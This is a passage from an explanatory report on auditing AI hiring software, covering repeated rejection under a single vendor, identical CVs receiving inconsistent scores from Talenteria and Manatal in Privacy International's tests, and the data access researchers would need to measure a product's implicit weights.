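They also found that the same people tended to be rejected repeatedly. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If applicants had been rejected independently for each position at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have received none. The researchers suggest that reliance on one vendor explains the difference, because rejections in the correspondence study by Kline and colleagues looked independent. That comparison is weak because Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even unconnected employers would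 tend to reject some of the same people.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring adverse impact separately for each position. They note that New York City's guidance for its required audits of hiring software appears to combine data across positions and employers, which could hide the kind of gap they found. The four-fifths rule's legal future in the United States is uncertain. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the federal guidelines behind the rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. According to the National Law Review, the agency responsible planned to rescind parts of the guidelines from January 2027. Researchers can still use the ratio as a statistic regardless.

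### Identical CVs with different scores

Privacy International tested two recruitment products, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026. Unlike pymetrics, Talenteria used language models to score CVs. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex*, the researchers created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. For each role, they submitted the same CV to all ten listings.

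Talenteria gave the legal officer's CV scores from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 and the technologist's from 1.9 to 3.3. Scores also varied when the researchers submitted ten copies to a single listing. Manatal scored the technologist's CV more consistently, giving eight of the ten copies 28%, but it scored a ChatGPT-written version at both 55% and 78%.

The copies were identical, so these tests measure noise rather than weights. The noise was large enough to affect decisions. The researchers set Talenteria to reject anyone scoring below 6, and two of the ten copies of the legal officer's CV fell below that line. Talenteria also applied the rule inconsistently, rejecting two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. An analyst who saw only which applications were rejected might look for a difference between the applicants that did not exist.

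One test did change a candidate's score, which rose from 60% to 70% when the researchers added a requirement for proficiency in English or another official United Nations language to the legal officer job in Manatal. The CV listed no language qualifications, but it was written in English, which is itself evidence of proficiency, so the product did not necessarily invent a qualification. If the score is a percentage of requirements met, adding one that the candidate meets would also raise it, for example from 3 out of 5 (60%) to 4 out of 6 (67%). This one test cannot distinguish these explanations, and the product's weights were not disclosed.

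In its reply, Talenteria (2026) said it had used GPT-4-generation models in the tests and had since moved to the GPT-5 family. The older version scored broad categories such as skills and education by default, while the newer one extracts specific requirements from each job description. Talenteria releases a new version about once a month, and some customers can choose their own model. Two employers using the product may therefore have screeners that weigh applicants' attributes differently, and either screener may change while a vacancy is open.

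### What access a causal test would need

Applicants in the European Union and the United Kingdom can request data about themselves, but one applicant's score does not show how it would change if the application were different. To measure the weights of a product in use, researchers would need to score edited copies of real applications. That requires:

- the full input behind each score, including the vendor's instructions, the employer's settings and any outside data
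- a record of the model version and settings
- the scores themselves, not just who passed
- a way to score edited copies repeatedly without sending them to employers.

Researchers could then draw a random sample of applications, remove a certificate from each one that lists it, and score both versions. The average difference is the certificate's implicit weight among applicants who have it. This avoids the unusual combinations of attributes in a factorial design, though some edits are harder to make, since deleting a degree can leave an unexplained gap of several years.

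The noise at Talenteria gives a rough idea of how many pairs are needed. Ten draws from a bell curve typically span about 3.1 standard deviations, so a range of 1.73 points suggests a standard deviation of about 0.56. The difference between two single scores then has a standard deviation of 0.56 · √2, or 0.79 points. With 400 pairs, noise would contribute a standard error of 0.04 points to the average difference.

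The pymetrics study shows that a vendor can provide some of this access. At the researchers' request, pymetrics scored a random sample of past applicants with 495 of its models, including models for jobs they had never applied for. Each of the 939 applicants with usable results received recommendations from at least 52 models. The test varied the model, not the applicant, so it did not measure how the models weigh attributes, but pymetrics could have scored edited applicant records in the same way. The data agreement allowed pymetrics to remove confidential information but not to veto the findings. It also required the researchers to delete the data when their access ended in December 2025, so checking the results would require a new agreement.

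Measuring how a product's scores affect recruiters would also require a record of whom they interviewed. If random variation in the scores puts identical applications on different sides of a cut-off, any difference in how often recruiters interview those applicants is an effect of the score, not of the applicants' qualifications.
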